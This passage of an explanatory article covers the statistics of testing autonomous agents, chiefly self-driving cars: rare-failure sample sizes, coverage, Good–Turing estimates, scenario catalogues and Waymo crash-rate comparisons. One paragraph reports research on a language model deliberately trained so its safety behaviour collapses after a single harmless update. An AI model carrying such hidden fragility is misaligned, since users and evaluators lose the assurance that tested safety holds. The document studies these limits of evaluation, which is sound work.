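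A clean result is weaker evidence when the failure is rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows this for AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur compares a riskier model with one that fails half as often, and asks how much likelier the safer model is to produce 520 clean replies:

| Failure rate of the riskier model | How much likelier a clean result is from the safer model |
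|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 14 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1.3 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1.003 times |

In the last row, the test barely distinguishes the two models. Kaur concludes that current safety benchmarks are large enough to detect common harms but several orders of magnitude too small to detect rare and catastrophic ones. Because AdvBench contains only harmful requests, finding no failures on it does not put an upper limit on the failure rate in everyday conversations.

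Kalra and Paddock give their results in miles and years, not money, but the cost is the number of trials multiplied by the price of each. If we assume that generating and grading a conversation costs one cent, the 30 million clean conversations would cost $300,000 and the 960 million would cost $9.6 million. Jeon and colleagues' robot simulator ran about 42 attempts an hour on one graphics processor. At that speed, a clean test for a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about three days, and one for a rate of one in a million takes about eight years. More processors would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the total processor time.

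### The curse of rarity

These formulas contain only the failure rate, not the number of things that can vary in a scenario, so crude Monte Carlo needs as many trials at a busy junction as on an empty road if the failure rate is the same. The number of variables begins to matter when a tester tries to find failures faster by working out where they are or training a program to learn this.

Liu and Feng define the curse of rarity as the combined effect of rare events and a very large number of variables. Dangerous events are so rare, among so many possible combinations of weather, roads and behaviour, that almost all the data contain very little information about them. Liu and Feng argue that this matters more than the shape of the distribution, which engineers often describe as a "long tail" of unusual situations.

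Suppose a car fails only when three independent conditions occur together, and each is present on one trip in 100. The failure then occurs on one trip in a million. A tester who knew the three conditions could stage the failure immediately. But if the tester had recorded 50 features of each trip and didn't know which mattered, they would have 19,600 possible groups of three to consider, and perhaps only one failure in a million trips to learn from.

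When some categories of data are much rarer than others, machine-learning researchers can compensate, for example by giving the rare examples more weight. Liu and Feng report that such methods usually cope with imbalances of less than 1,000 to one, but that the imbalance in safety-critical driving data often exceeds a million to one. The imbalance is even greater for failures that require a sequence of errors. A car that misidentifies an object in one camera frame may come to no harm, but it may crash if it does so in several consecutive frames, which happens much less often.

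Liu and Feng also prove a theorem about how this affects training. A neural network learns by making repeated small changes to its parameters. The gradient gives the direction of each change, and the training program estimates it by averaging over a batch of data. Let Yᵢ be one component of the gradient calculated from sample i, and divide all samples into critical events, B, and ordinary ones, A. The theorem compares two estimates:

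- the usual one, which averages Yᵢ over all n samples
- a filtered one, which sets Yᵢ to zero for every ordinary sample and still divides by n

The rarity, r, is −log₁₀ P(B), so r is 6 if one sample in a million is critical. The theorem requires two assumptions:

1. Ordinary samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so the average of Y over A is zero.
2. The average of Y² is the same for critical samples as for all samples.

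With the first assumption, both estimates are correct on average and the filtered one has no more variance than the other. Adding the second gives:

variance of the usual estimate ≥ 10^r × variance of the filtered estimate

The proof starts from the variance of a single sample, which is the average of Y² minus the square of the average of Y. The filter leaves the average of Y unchanged because ordinary samples added nothing to it. But they made up nearly all of the average of Y², and by the second assumption only a share of 10^(−r) of that average remains after filtering. If r is 6, the filter reduces the variance by a factor of at least a million and the typical error by a factor of at least 1,000.

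Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly in practice. The first is plausible when a network is being trained to cause car crashes, since it learns almost nothing about dangerous manoeuvres from a quiet stretch of road. The second is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random and its gradients have little to do with danger. Later, critical samples may produce larger gradients. If their average Y² were 100 times the overall average, the guaranteed reduction would fall from a factor of a million to a factor of 10,000.

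The filter also can't produce critical samples that the data lack. If one sample in a million is critical, a batch of 1,000 contains none 99.9% of the time. The filtered estimate is then zero, so the network learns nothing from that batch, even though the estimate's variance is low.

The rarity of failures affects many of the methods meant to make testing cheaper. In some of them, the tester is itself a neural network that controls the vehicles around the car and learns which manoeuvres cause the car to fail. It has to learn from crashes and near-crashes, which are rare in ordinary simulated traffic and become rarer as the car gets safer. Trained testers therefore need a way to encounter dangerous moments more often and a filter that discards the ordinary ones. Liu and Feng's earlier method, dense deep reinforcement learning, trains only on the critical moments.

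Deciding which moments are critical is difficult and, according to Liu and Feng, depends on the task. For example, a filter that keeps only the moments when two vehicles are close together would discard the moment, several seconds earlier, when the car misread a sign and entered the wrong lane. The first assumption would then be false, and the tester might never learn to cause that failure.

The theorem concerns networks that learn from sampled gradients, so it doesn't rule out quicker ways of learning. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in less than 100 hours, and suggest models with better general reasoning might also need fewer examples of danger.

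### Larger fleets

Kalra and Paddock got 400 years by assuming a fleet of only 100 cars. In December 2025, on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called that calculation "just silly". He pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven an hour a day, 250 days a year, at 25 miles per hour, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years.

Jones's arithmetic is right, but the larger fleet still has to drive the 8.8 billion miles. At the human death rate, about 96 people would die over that distance, the same number as with 100 cars. The miles may also be less informative than they seem, because one software fault could affect all 100,000 cars.

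Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied to Jones that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a car is safe enough to release in large numbers. Data from a fleet of 100,000 cars can show only whether a car already released in large numbers has proved safe enough. He compared this with aviation, where past statistics show regulators that most large airliners have had few accidents, but regulators have to decide in advance whether a new type will be an exception. Strigini and Bev Littlewood had made a related argument about aircraft software in 1993. By the rule of three, a claim of less than one accident per billion hours would need about 3 billion hours of accident-free operation, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. Strigini says the flying done before certification added almost nothing to engineers' existing confidence.

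Companies collect much of their evidence after release. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By then it had been carrying passengers for years. A company can limit the danger by expanding in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and others that ties each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction of how long the cars will continue without a failure. The company starts with a small fleet while the prediction is weak and adds cars as safe miles accumulate.

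### An uncertain benchmark

Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as a known number, which they say makes their mileage figures too low. If the benchmark is also an estimate, the tester has to compare two uncertain rates, which takes more miles. But with 32,719 deaths in 2013, the random error in the national death rate is only about 0.6%, and it matters much less than changes in the rate from year to year.

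NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, reports in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* that there were 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014 and 1.38 in 2021. It announced separately that the rate had fallen to 1.10 by 2025. A car 20% safer than the drivers of 2021 would therefore be only about as safe as the drivers of 2025. In a test that lasts for years, the benchmark could change even if the car stays the same.

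For injuries and crashes, the bigger problem is underreporting. One estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite puts the true human crash rate at 382 per 100 million miles, about twice the reported 190. With the higher benchmark, showing a 20% improvement would take about 32 million miles instead of 65 million. But if the car's sensors record every crash while human drivers report only half of theirs, comparing the car with the reported rate makes it look worse than it is.

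### Updates and the accumulated record

All the formulas assume that every trial tests the same agent, but developers update their software often. If the imagined fleet of 100 cars received a new version every three months, each version would drive about 5.5 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, the rule of three would put an upper limit of 55 deaths per 100 million miles on the death rate, about 50 times the human rate. The total mileage would grow every year, but no version would have driven enough to support the claim.

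Opinions differ on how much of the record from earlier versions of a system a tester may keep. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. It adds that using data from earlier versions is probably infeasible for components built with machine learning, because nobody can explain the models well enough. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that engineers have long used the records of older mechanical systems to assess new ones, but that this is harder with software because a small change to a program can introduce a failure unrelated to any earlier one.

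Discarding the earlier test record after every update is also hard to defend. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, argue that repeating large road tests for every version seems unaffordable. They study the case in which a developer can show that the new version is safer than the old one, barring a major error in the design or the analysis. In that case the old version's record can support much stronger claims about the new version, especially soon after the change.

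*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much an old operating record might still count as evidence after conditions change. In its example, the car's software stays the same and the season changes from winter to summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is below one in 10,000 scenarios. From this, the paper works out how confident the assessor can be that the summer rate is below one in 1,000.

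After 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter testing, that confidence is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate that about 120 extra summer scenarios would raise it by the same amount. More winter driving would add less and less, because it cannot reduce the 10% chance the assessor gives to summer being worse. The researchers plan to extend the method to software updates, for which the doubt might be larger.

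There is evidence that a small update can undo a language model's good test result. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) describes a version of Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model, that researchers deliberately trained to be fragile. After a single training step on harmless data, its safety scores fell sharply, and they were still low after hundreds of steps. Because the weakness was deliberate, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect. But it does show that no number of tests of a model's outputs before an update can guarantee how it will behave afterwards.

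## Which failure-prone situations the sample misses

A natural sample includes common situations many times but misses most rare ones, so its size doesn't show whether it includes the situations in which the agent is likely to fail. Engineers describe how many of these situations a test includes as its "coverage", but they use the word for several different quantities, and a test can score almost perfectly on some of them without finding any faults.

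### Three meanings of coverage

A scenario type is a group of similar scenarios, such as all those in which a car cuts in. Coverage can mean the share of listed scenario types that occurred in the test, the combined probability of those types in the natural environment, or the share of the agent's failures that the test found.

Suppose a tester lists 200 types. Of these, 190 are equally common and together make up 99.99% of trips, while the other ten each occur on one trip in 100,000. The car always fails in eight of the rare types, and it fails one time in 1,000 in two of the common ones. After 5,000 trips, the most likely result is:

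| Meaning of coverage | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Listed types that occurred | 190 of 200 | 95% |
| Natural probability of those types | 9,999 trips in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Failure-prone types in which the tester saw a failure | 0 of 10 | 0% |

About 58% of such tests would give exactly these scores. Each common type of situation occurred about 26 times, too few to reveal a failure that happens once in 1,000 times. None of the rare types occurred, although eight of them account for almost 90% of the car's failure rate.

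The share of failures found matters most for safety, but nobody can calculate it without knowing about the failures still undiscovered. Testers therefore tend to report the share of situation types they have tested, which depends on how finely they divide situations into types. Li and colleagues, for example, describe a cut-in by two variables, a gap of up to 90 metres and a relative speed between −20 and 10 metres per second. Steps of 10 metres and 5 metres per second give 54 types, which 100 well-placed tests could cover completely. Steps of 1 metre and 1 metre per second give 2,700 types, of which the same tests would cover less than 4%. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, give this arbitrariness as one reason coverage is a poor guide to when testing can stop.

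Random routes can also miss entire types of road layout. The ten built-in maps of the driving simulator Carla contain only two roundabouts in total (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*), and a car that follows random routes through those maps will rarely reach either.

Spreading tests evenly over each variable's range improves coverage of single variables much more than coverage of their combinations. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each variable into equal intervals and samples from every one. With 100 intervals per variable, 100 tests reach every interval of every variable, but only 1% of the 10,000 pairs of intervals for any two variables.

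### The probability of an unseen situation

A tester can estimate how much natural probability the sample has missed without knowing what the missing situations are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the method while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. If a sample of n observations contains N₁ types that occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is:

probability that the next observation is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / n

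To see why, imagine n + 1 trips in random order. The last trip is of a new type exactly when no other trip shares its type. Every trip is equally likely to come last, so the probability of a new type is the expected number of types that occur once among the n + 1 trips, divided by n + 1. The tester has only n trips, but this makes little difference when n is large.

Suppose a company labels 20,000 trips and finds that 60 types of situation occurred only once. The estimated probability that the next trip involves a new type is 60/20,000, or 0.3%. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week would then encounter situations absent from the sample on about 1,500 of them. The car may handle most of these situations well, so 0.3% isn't its failure rate. If it failed in 1% of them, they would add 3 failures per 100,000 trips, and if it failed in all of them, they would add 300.

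The Good–Turing estimate is poor when few types occur exactly once. In the example with 200 types, about 61% of tests would contain none of the rare types and no type that occurred only once, so the estimate would be zero even though the ten unseen types have a combined probability of one in 10,000. Most other tests would contain one rare type and give an estimate of two in 10,000. Like the crude failure rate, the estimate is about right on average but inaccurate for individual tests.

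A tester whose estimated probability of unseen types is zero can keep the list of types unchanged and collect a second sample. If no new type appears in 5,000 further trips, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.06%, at 95% confidence, on the probability that a trip includes a type outside the list.

Both calculations need types that distinguish the situations that matter to the agent. If the tester records the exact position of every vehicle, each trip is its own type, N₁ equals n, and the estimate is 100%. With only "day" and "night" as types, the estimate is almost certainly zero.

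The observations must also be independent. If 30 cars pass the same flooded street in one afternoon, flooding counts as a type seen 30 times, although the sample contains only one flood. Such clustering makes the estimated probability of encountering an unseen type too low.

The method fails most seriously when conditions change, because it requires the next trip to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks as causes of change, and people's requests to language models change too. A company can also change the distribution by sending its cars onto a new kind of road.

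### Waymo's cars on freeways

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the next day another Waymo car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

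The company's crash record was very good at the time. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the ban alongside Waymo's figures for more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

Those figures don't contradict the regulator's decision, because they cover only crashes on surface streets. Waymo says its freeway mileage is still too limited for a comparison with human drivers. It also says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided in the construction zones on Route 101, so those incidents would not have counted as failures even on a city street.

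Adding freeway crashes to the average might not have revealed a weakness either. For example, a car might crash 80% less often per mile than human drivers on streets but five times as often on freeways. If freeways made up 2% of its miles and human drivers crashed at the same rate on both, its overall crash rate would still be about 70% below theirs.

A large denominator can also hide a weakness. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that Waymo said in May its cars safely passed construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Three entries into a closed freeway are a tiny fraction of that. But the figure doesn't separate freeway closures from side streets with a few cones, so the failure rate at freeway closures could be much higher than the average. Because the three cars entered the same closure on the same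 day, their errors probably had a common cause, which makes them weaker evidence about the rate than three unrelated failures.

The weakness persisted after Waymo first found it. The company had paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and gradually resumed them from late July. In between, it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The regulator noted that the November incidents came after those corrections. Closures differ in their signs, lighting and layout, so a fix that works at the ones already seen may not work at the next.

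CBS News lists other situations that caused trouble while the cars were in service, including flooded streets, stopped school buses and a power cut in San Francisco. These are all uncommon on an ordinary trip.

A short record in a new place can also make a car look worse than it is. According to Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, the IIHS study found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles but slightly more often in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles and was still testing. By June 2026 the company had driven 21 million miles in Austin and, by its own count, had 84% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. The early result was a poor forecast of the later one, but not necessarily because of bad luck, since the two studies count different kinds of crash and the software changed in between.

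### Testing from a catalogue

The usual remedy for missing situations is to stage them. In scenario-based testing, the tester builds a catalogue of situations and tests the dangerous ones directly:

1. The tester defines the conditions that the agent's developers designed it for, known as the operational design domain. For a car, this might be dry city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h.
2. The tester divides the domain into types and gives each type a range of values. For instance, a pedestrian steps out between 5 and 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 to 50 km/h.
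3. The tester picks specific values, usually difficult ones, and runs those cases in a simulator or on a track.
4. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester weights the result for each type by how often that type occurs in real use.

Zhao and colleagues write the last step as the sum for μ given earlier, with types in place of single scenarios:

μ = Σ μᵢ · pᵢ

Here μᵢ is the failure rate within type i, and pᵢ is the natural probability of that type. Suppose a pedestrian steps out on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian 2% of the time. A tester who stages this situation 1,000 times will see about 20 collisions. Observing that many in natural driving would take about 10 million trips. This type of situation adds 0.02 × 0.0001, or two failures per million trips, to μ.

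The saving depends on information from outside the test. Records of ordinary traffic can supply pᵢ, but a type that nobody listed adds nothing to the sum, however often the car fails in it. Within each type, the tester must also sample values as often as they occur in traffic, or correct for sampling the hard ones too often. If the 1,000 pedestrians all stepped out at the last moment, the 2% would apply only to last-moment cases. Many testers, including Liu and colleagues in their examination of Autoware.Universe, omit the weighting and so get no estimate of μ.

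### When to stop

Zhao and colleagues object that scenario-based testing has no sound rule for when to stop. There are far too many possible combinations of values to test them all, so testers often stop when they reach a coverage target. But even 100% coverage of a catalogue shows only which parts of it the tests exercised, not how often the agent will still fail in use.

Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make the agent much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of normal operation. A tester could remove dozens of such faults and reduce the failure rate far less than by removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

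To compare the two ways of testing, they adapt a model from software engineering. An agent has a single fault, which causes failures at rate q in natural use. If a test reveals the fault, the developer removes it completely and introduces no new one. After t natural trials, the expected failure rate is:

q · (1 − q)^t

With a catalogue, the tester runs tᵢ tests of type i, each with a chance dᵢ of revealing the fault. The expected rate afterwards is q multiplied by (1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ for every type in turn. Suppose there are 100 types and the tester can afford 10,000 tests, either natural trips or 100 tests of each type. The fault affects only one type, and the catalogue tests draw that type's values as they naturally occur. The better method then depends on how common the type is:

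| | Fault in a rare type | Fault in a common type |
|---|---|---|
| How often the type occurs | 1 trip in 10,000 | 1 trip in 5 |
| How often the car fails in it | 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 2,000 |
| Failure rate in natural use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that natural trips miss the fault | 90% | 37% |
| Chance that the catalogue tests miss it | less than 0.01% | 95% |

The catalogue does better than natural trips only when the affected type makes up less than its equal share of natural trips, here one in 100. In this example, the fault that the catalogue misses causes ten times as many failures in use. If the affected type is missing from the catalogue, every dᵢ is zero and no number of tests will reveal the fault.

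Zhao and colleagues argue that testers should keep using scenarios, and that the decision to stop testing should depend on how much remaining risk the assessor will accept. They argue that the tests can support an estimate of that risk if they reflect how often each scenario type, and each variation within it, occurs naturally.

### What a pass or a failure proves

Li, Sifakis and colleagues defend the use of critical scenarios, arguing that ordinary driving reaches rare and complex incidents too slowly. They also describe conditions under which a limited set of tests would be enough. They call an autopilot "rational" if passing a hard test means that it would also pass easier ones. It has "determinacy" if completing a manoeuvre from one state means that it could also complete it from every state along the way. If an autopilot had both properties, a tester would need to run only the hardest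 feasible cases of each type.

That would solve much of the stopping problem, but most of the eight open autopilots that Li, Sifakis and colleagues tested lacked the two properties it requires. A car that avoids a vehicle cutting in 10 metres ahead may therefore hit one that cuts in 15 metres ahead. They conclude that current methods can't give strong enough guarantees and recommend that developers design autopilots to have both properties.

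A failure can also be misleading, because programs that search for crashes often create ones that no driver could have avoided. Li, Sifakis and colleagues cite a manual review that found the surrounding vehicles at fault in 151 of 192 crashes produced by a tool called AV-Fuzzer. In another study, the surrounding vehicles caused all 1,109 crashes. Counting such crashes against the car being tested would make μᵢ far too high.

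Mehta and colleagues address the same problem for agents in general by giving each task to a separate planning program. If the planner finds a safe solution and the agent fails, they attribute the failure to the agent. If the planner finds none, they treat the task as impossible, as when a newly placed pallet blocks every route through a warehouse. But the planner searches only to a limited depth, so a very hard task might look impossible.

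Most staged tests also take place in simulators, where the failure rate may differ from the real one. Zhao and colleagues propose measuring how large that difference may be and extending the estimated range by that amount in each direction. In their invented example, 500 real scenarios contain 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. An improved simulator then produces 1,415 near misses in 50,000 scenarios, or 2.8%. The range is 2.7% to 3.0% when it accounts only for chance variation, and 0.7% to 5.0% with an allowance of two percentage points for simulator error.

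The 500 real scenarios alone give a 95% interval of about 1.8% to 5.0%, so the 50,000 simulated scenarios add almost nothing. A smaller allowance would make the simulated scenarios useful, but the tester would need more real trials to justify it.

### Choosing a handful of scenarios

A regulator or an outside laboratory may be able to afford only a few tests of each car. Li and colleagues called this the few-shot testing problem in 2024 and proposed choosing the whole set of scenarios in advance, so that each one represents as many similar scenarios as possible. The estimate is a weighted sum:

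estimated μ = Σ P(F | xᵢ) · wᵢ

The weight wᵢ is the total natural probability of the scenarios that are more like xᵢ than like any other chosen scenario. In ordinary natural sampling, every weight would be 1/n. Here, one easy scenario can represent a large region where nearly every car is safe, leaving more tests for the region where cars differ.

Li and colleagues chose the set using surrogate models, which are easy-to-run stand-ins for the car under test. They calculated the crash rate over all cut-ins for each of four models of human drivers, from cautious to aggressive. They then started with a random set of scenarios and adjusted it step by step to reduce the largest gap between those crash rates and the estimates from the set. They also penalised scenarios when similar ones would have different outcomes. If the real car behaves like some mixture of the four models, the error in its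 estimated crash rate can't exceed the largest remaining gap.

The car in their simulated experiment was not such a mixture. They repeated each method 100 times and compared the average errors, given here in crashes per 1,000 cut-ins:

| Method | 5 scenarios | 10 scenarios | 20 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sampling | 10.7 | 8.61 | 6.05 |
| Even sampling of all cut-ins | 3.74 | 2.83 | 1.71 |
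| Few-shot testing | 1.11 | 1.06 | 0.85 |

Most of the natural samples contained no crash, so their estimated crash rate was zero. A sample of five with one crash would give an estimate of 200 per 1,000, which explains the large average error. Few-shot testing was much more accurate, but its error of about 1 per 1,000 is still large compared with the four driver models' crash rates, which were between 0.46 and 4.9 per 1,000.

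Going from five to 20 scenarios also helped it less, cutting its error by less than a quarter, while the error from sampling evenly fell by more than half. This is probably because much of the remaining error came from differences between the car and the driver models, which a few more scenarios do little to correct.

The experiment covered one type of scenario with only two variables. With dozens of variables, the nearest tested case may not be very similar. For the autopilots that Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe, a pass in one case may also reveal little about similar cases. Later methods try to correct the surrogate model during the test. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents* (2025), for example, adapts it to the agent under test, so the choice of scenarios depends less on how well the tester predicted the agent's behaviour.

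## Comparing a deployed fleet with human drivers

Waymo's driverless cars have produced the largest public record of an autonomous agent in ordinary use. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Other companies must also report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate.

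To compare the fleet with human drivers, researchers decide which crashes to include, count the fleet's crashes and miles, and work out how often people crash on similar roads. They then correct the human rate for crashes that people never report and divide one rate by the other.

### Crashes and miles

Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, while drivers usually report only crashes that cause an injury or substantial damage. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that should appear in both sets of records: those that injure anyone, those that deploy an airbag, and those that seriously injure or kill someone. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone inside or outside its car.

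The fleet's crash rate and the human crash rate must also count the same thing. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and both vehicles contributed miles. Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a rate of 3.3, and comparing that with 1.9 would make the fleet look over 70% more dangerous than human drivers.

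### The human benchmark

Waymo's researchers calculate the human crash rate by dividing the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes in the counties where Waymo's cars operate by official estimates of the miles driven there. They exclude freeway driving from both the human and the Waymo data.

Since March 2025 Waymo has also adjusted the benchmark for where in each city its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre, so that they average 2.8 overall. If robotaxis do 60% of their driving in the centre, the fair benchmark is 4.4, the average for people driving the same mix of streets. The adjustment does not account for time of day, because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

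### Unreported crashes

Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes and half of all crashes, according to IIHS. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human figure. It uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the recorded ones are 68% of the total:

corrected human rate = police-reported rate / 0.68

Correcting for underreporting raises the injury benchmark by 47%. The correction uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes that Waymo now reports would still be about 74%. Waymo makes no correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

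Teoh and colleagues removed from Waymo's count the crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported, instead of adjusting the human figure. Of the 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in their sample, they classed 25 as police-reportable and 39 as "maybe". Their published rate counts both groups, 64 crashes in total, and is 68% below the human rate. Counting only the 25 would have put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate, and counting all 372 would have put it 84% above.

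The federal records, which provide a partial check on this coding, mention police involvement in 68% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues classed as reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. Sensible coding would be expected to produce this order, although the 16% shows that the researchers and the people at the scene sometimes disagreed.

### The rate ratio and its interval

The rate ratio is the fleet's crash rate divided by the human rate. If the fleet had a crashes in m miles and human drivers had b crashes in M miles:

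rate ratio = (a / m) / (b / M)

A ratio of 1 means that the two crash equally often, and a ratio of 0.32 means that the fleet crashes 68% less often. For an approximate 95% confidence interval, the researcher multiplies and divides the ratio by:

e^(1.96 · √(1/a + 1/b))

Teoh and colleagues compared 64 Waymo crashes with 900,509 crashes involving human drivers. The square root of 1/64 + 1/900,509 is 0.125, so dividing and multiplying the ratio of Waymo's crash rate to the human rate by e^(1.96 × 0.125), or 1.28, gives its 95% confidence interval. The interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40, which puts Waymo's rate between 60% and 75% below the human rate.

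Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the fleet's count of 64. Waymo calculates that once a benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, further human miles hardly change the interval. Waymo itself uses an exact method, which works better for small counts. It measures how far the fleet's share of the combined crashes departs from its share of the combined miles, since the two shares would be equal on average if the fleet and human drivers crashed at the same rate per mile.

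Neither method accounts for errors in the benchmark. If a poor correction makes the human rate 20% too high, the ratio will be about 17% too low, however many miles the fleet drives.

### The RAVE checklist

Because so many choices affect the ratio, researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other organisations agreed on a list of good practices, which Scanlon and colleagues published in 2025 as the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. It applies to studies of crashes that have already happened, not to decisions about whether a new car is ready for release.

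A central recommendation of the checklist is to reconcile the different rules for reporting crashes. It also recommends matching the human data to the fleet's driving as closely as the records allow. Teoh and colleagues cite the checklist to justify counting the "maybe" cases, which made Waymo's result less favourable.

Another recommendation is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Suppose one car averages 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another averages 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. The first car has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer, but the improvements look equal in miles per crash because both cars gain 250,000 miles.

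Waymo has published an assessment of its own research against the checklist, and work is under way to make the checklist an international standard. A researcher who follows it can still get a wrong answer, because even carefully matched data may leave out something important, such as how many miles people drive drunk.

### Results by crash type

Waymo's researchers published the most detailed journal analysis. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. It sorts crashes into eleven groups, such as collisions between vehicles at intersections, collisions with pedestrians and single-vehicle crashes, and compares Waymo's crash rate in each group with that of human drivers.

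Waymo's overall rates of injury, airbag-deployment and serious-injury crashes were significantly lower than those of human drivers. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (95% interval 76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists or a single vehicle were also significantly rarer, as were secondary crashes, in which an earlier collision leads to another.

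Kusano and colleagues found no group in which Waymo did significantly worse, but some groups were too small to show whether it did better or worse. At Waymo's current benchmark, human drivers would average about three head-on crashes with an airbag deployment over 56.7 million miles. They would have a 7% chance of having none, so even if Waymo had no such crashes, that could not have established a reduction.

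The company's figures through June 2026 use nearly five times as many miles:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The serious-injury result is based on very few events. The percentages imply three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. An exact Poisson interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

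Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies considerably by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected of human drivers. They had seven injury crashes with pedestrians against an expected 93, and nine with cyclists against an expected 65. The reduction was only 48% for rear-end crashes (88 against an expected 169), which now make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. It is still unclear whether Waymo has fewer head-on crashes in which an airbag deploys, since it had nine against an expected 13.

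### The insurance institute's study

Teoh and colleagues analysed some of the same miles with their own definition of a crash and their own benchmark. Their overall figure of 68% conceals large differences between cities. In the table below, the expected crashes are the human rate in each area multiplied by Waymo's miles there, and the intervals come from the formula given earlier:

| Area | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
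|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 131 | 0.24 (0.17–0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 38 | 0.65 (0.44–0.96) |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 21 | 0.29 (0.13–0.64) |
| Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 1.03 (0.26–4.1) |

Austin's higher ratio means little, because two crashes in 555,000 miles are consistent with either a quarter of the human crash rate or four times that rate.

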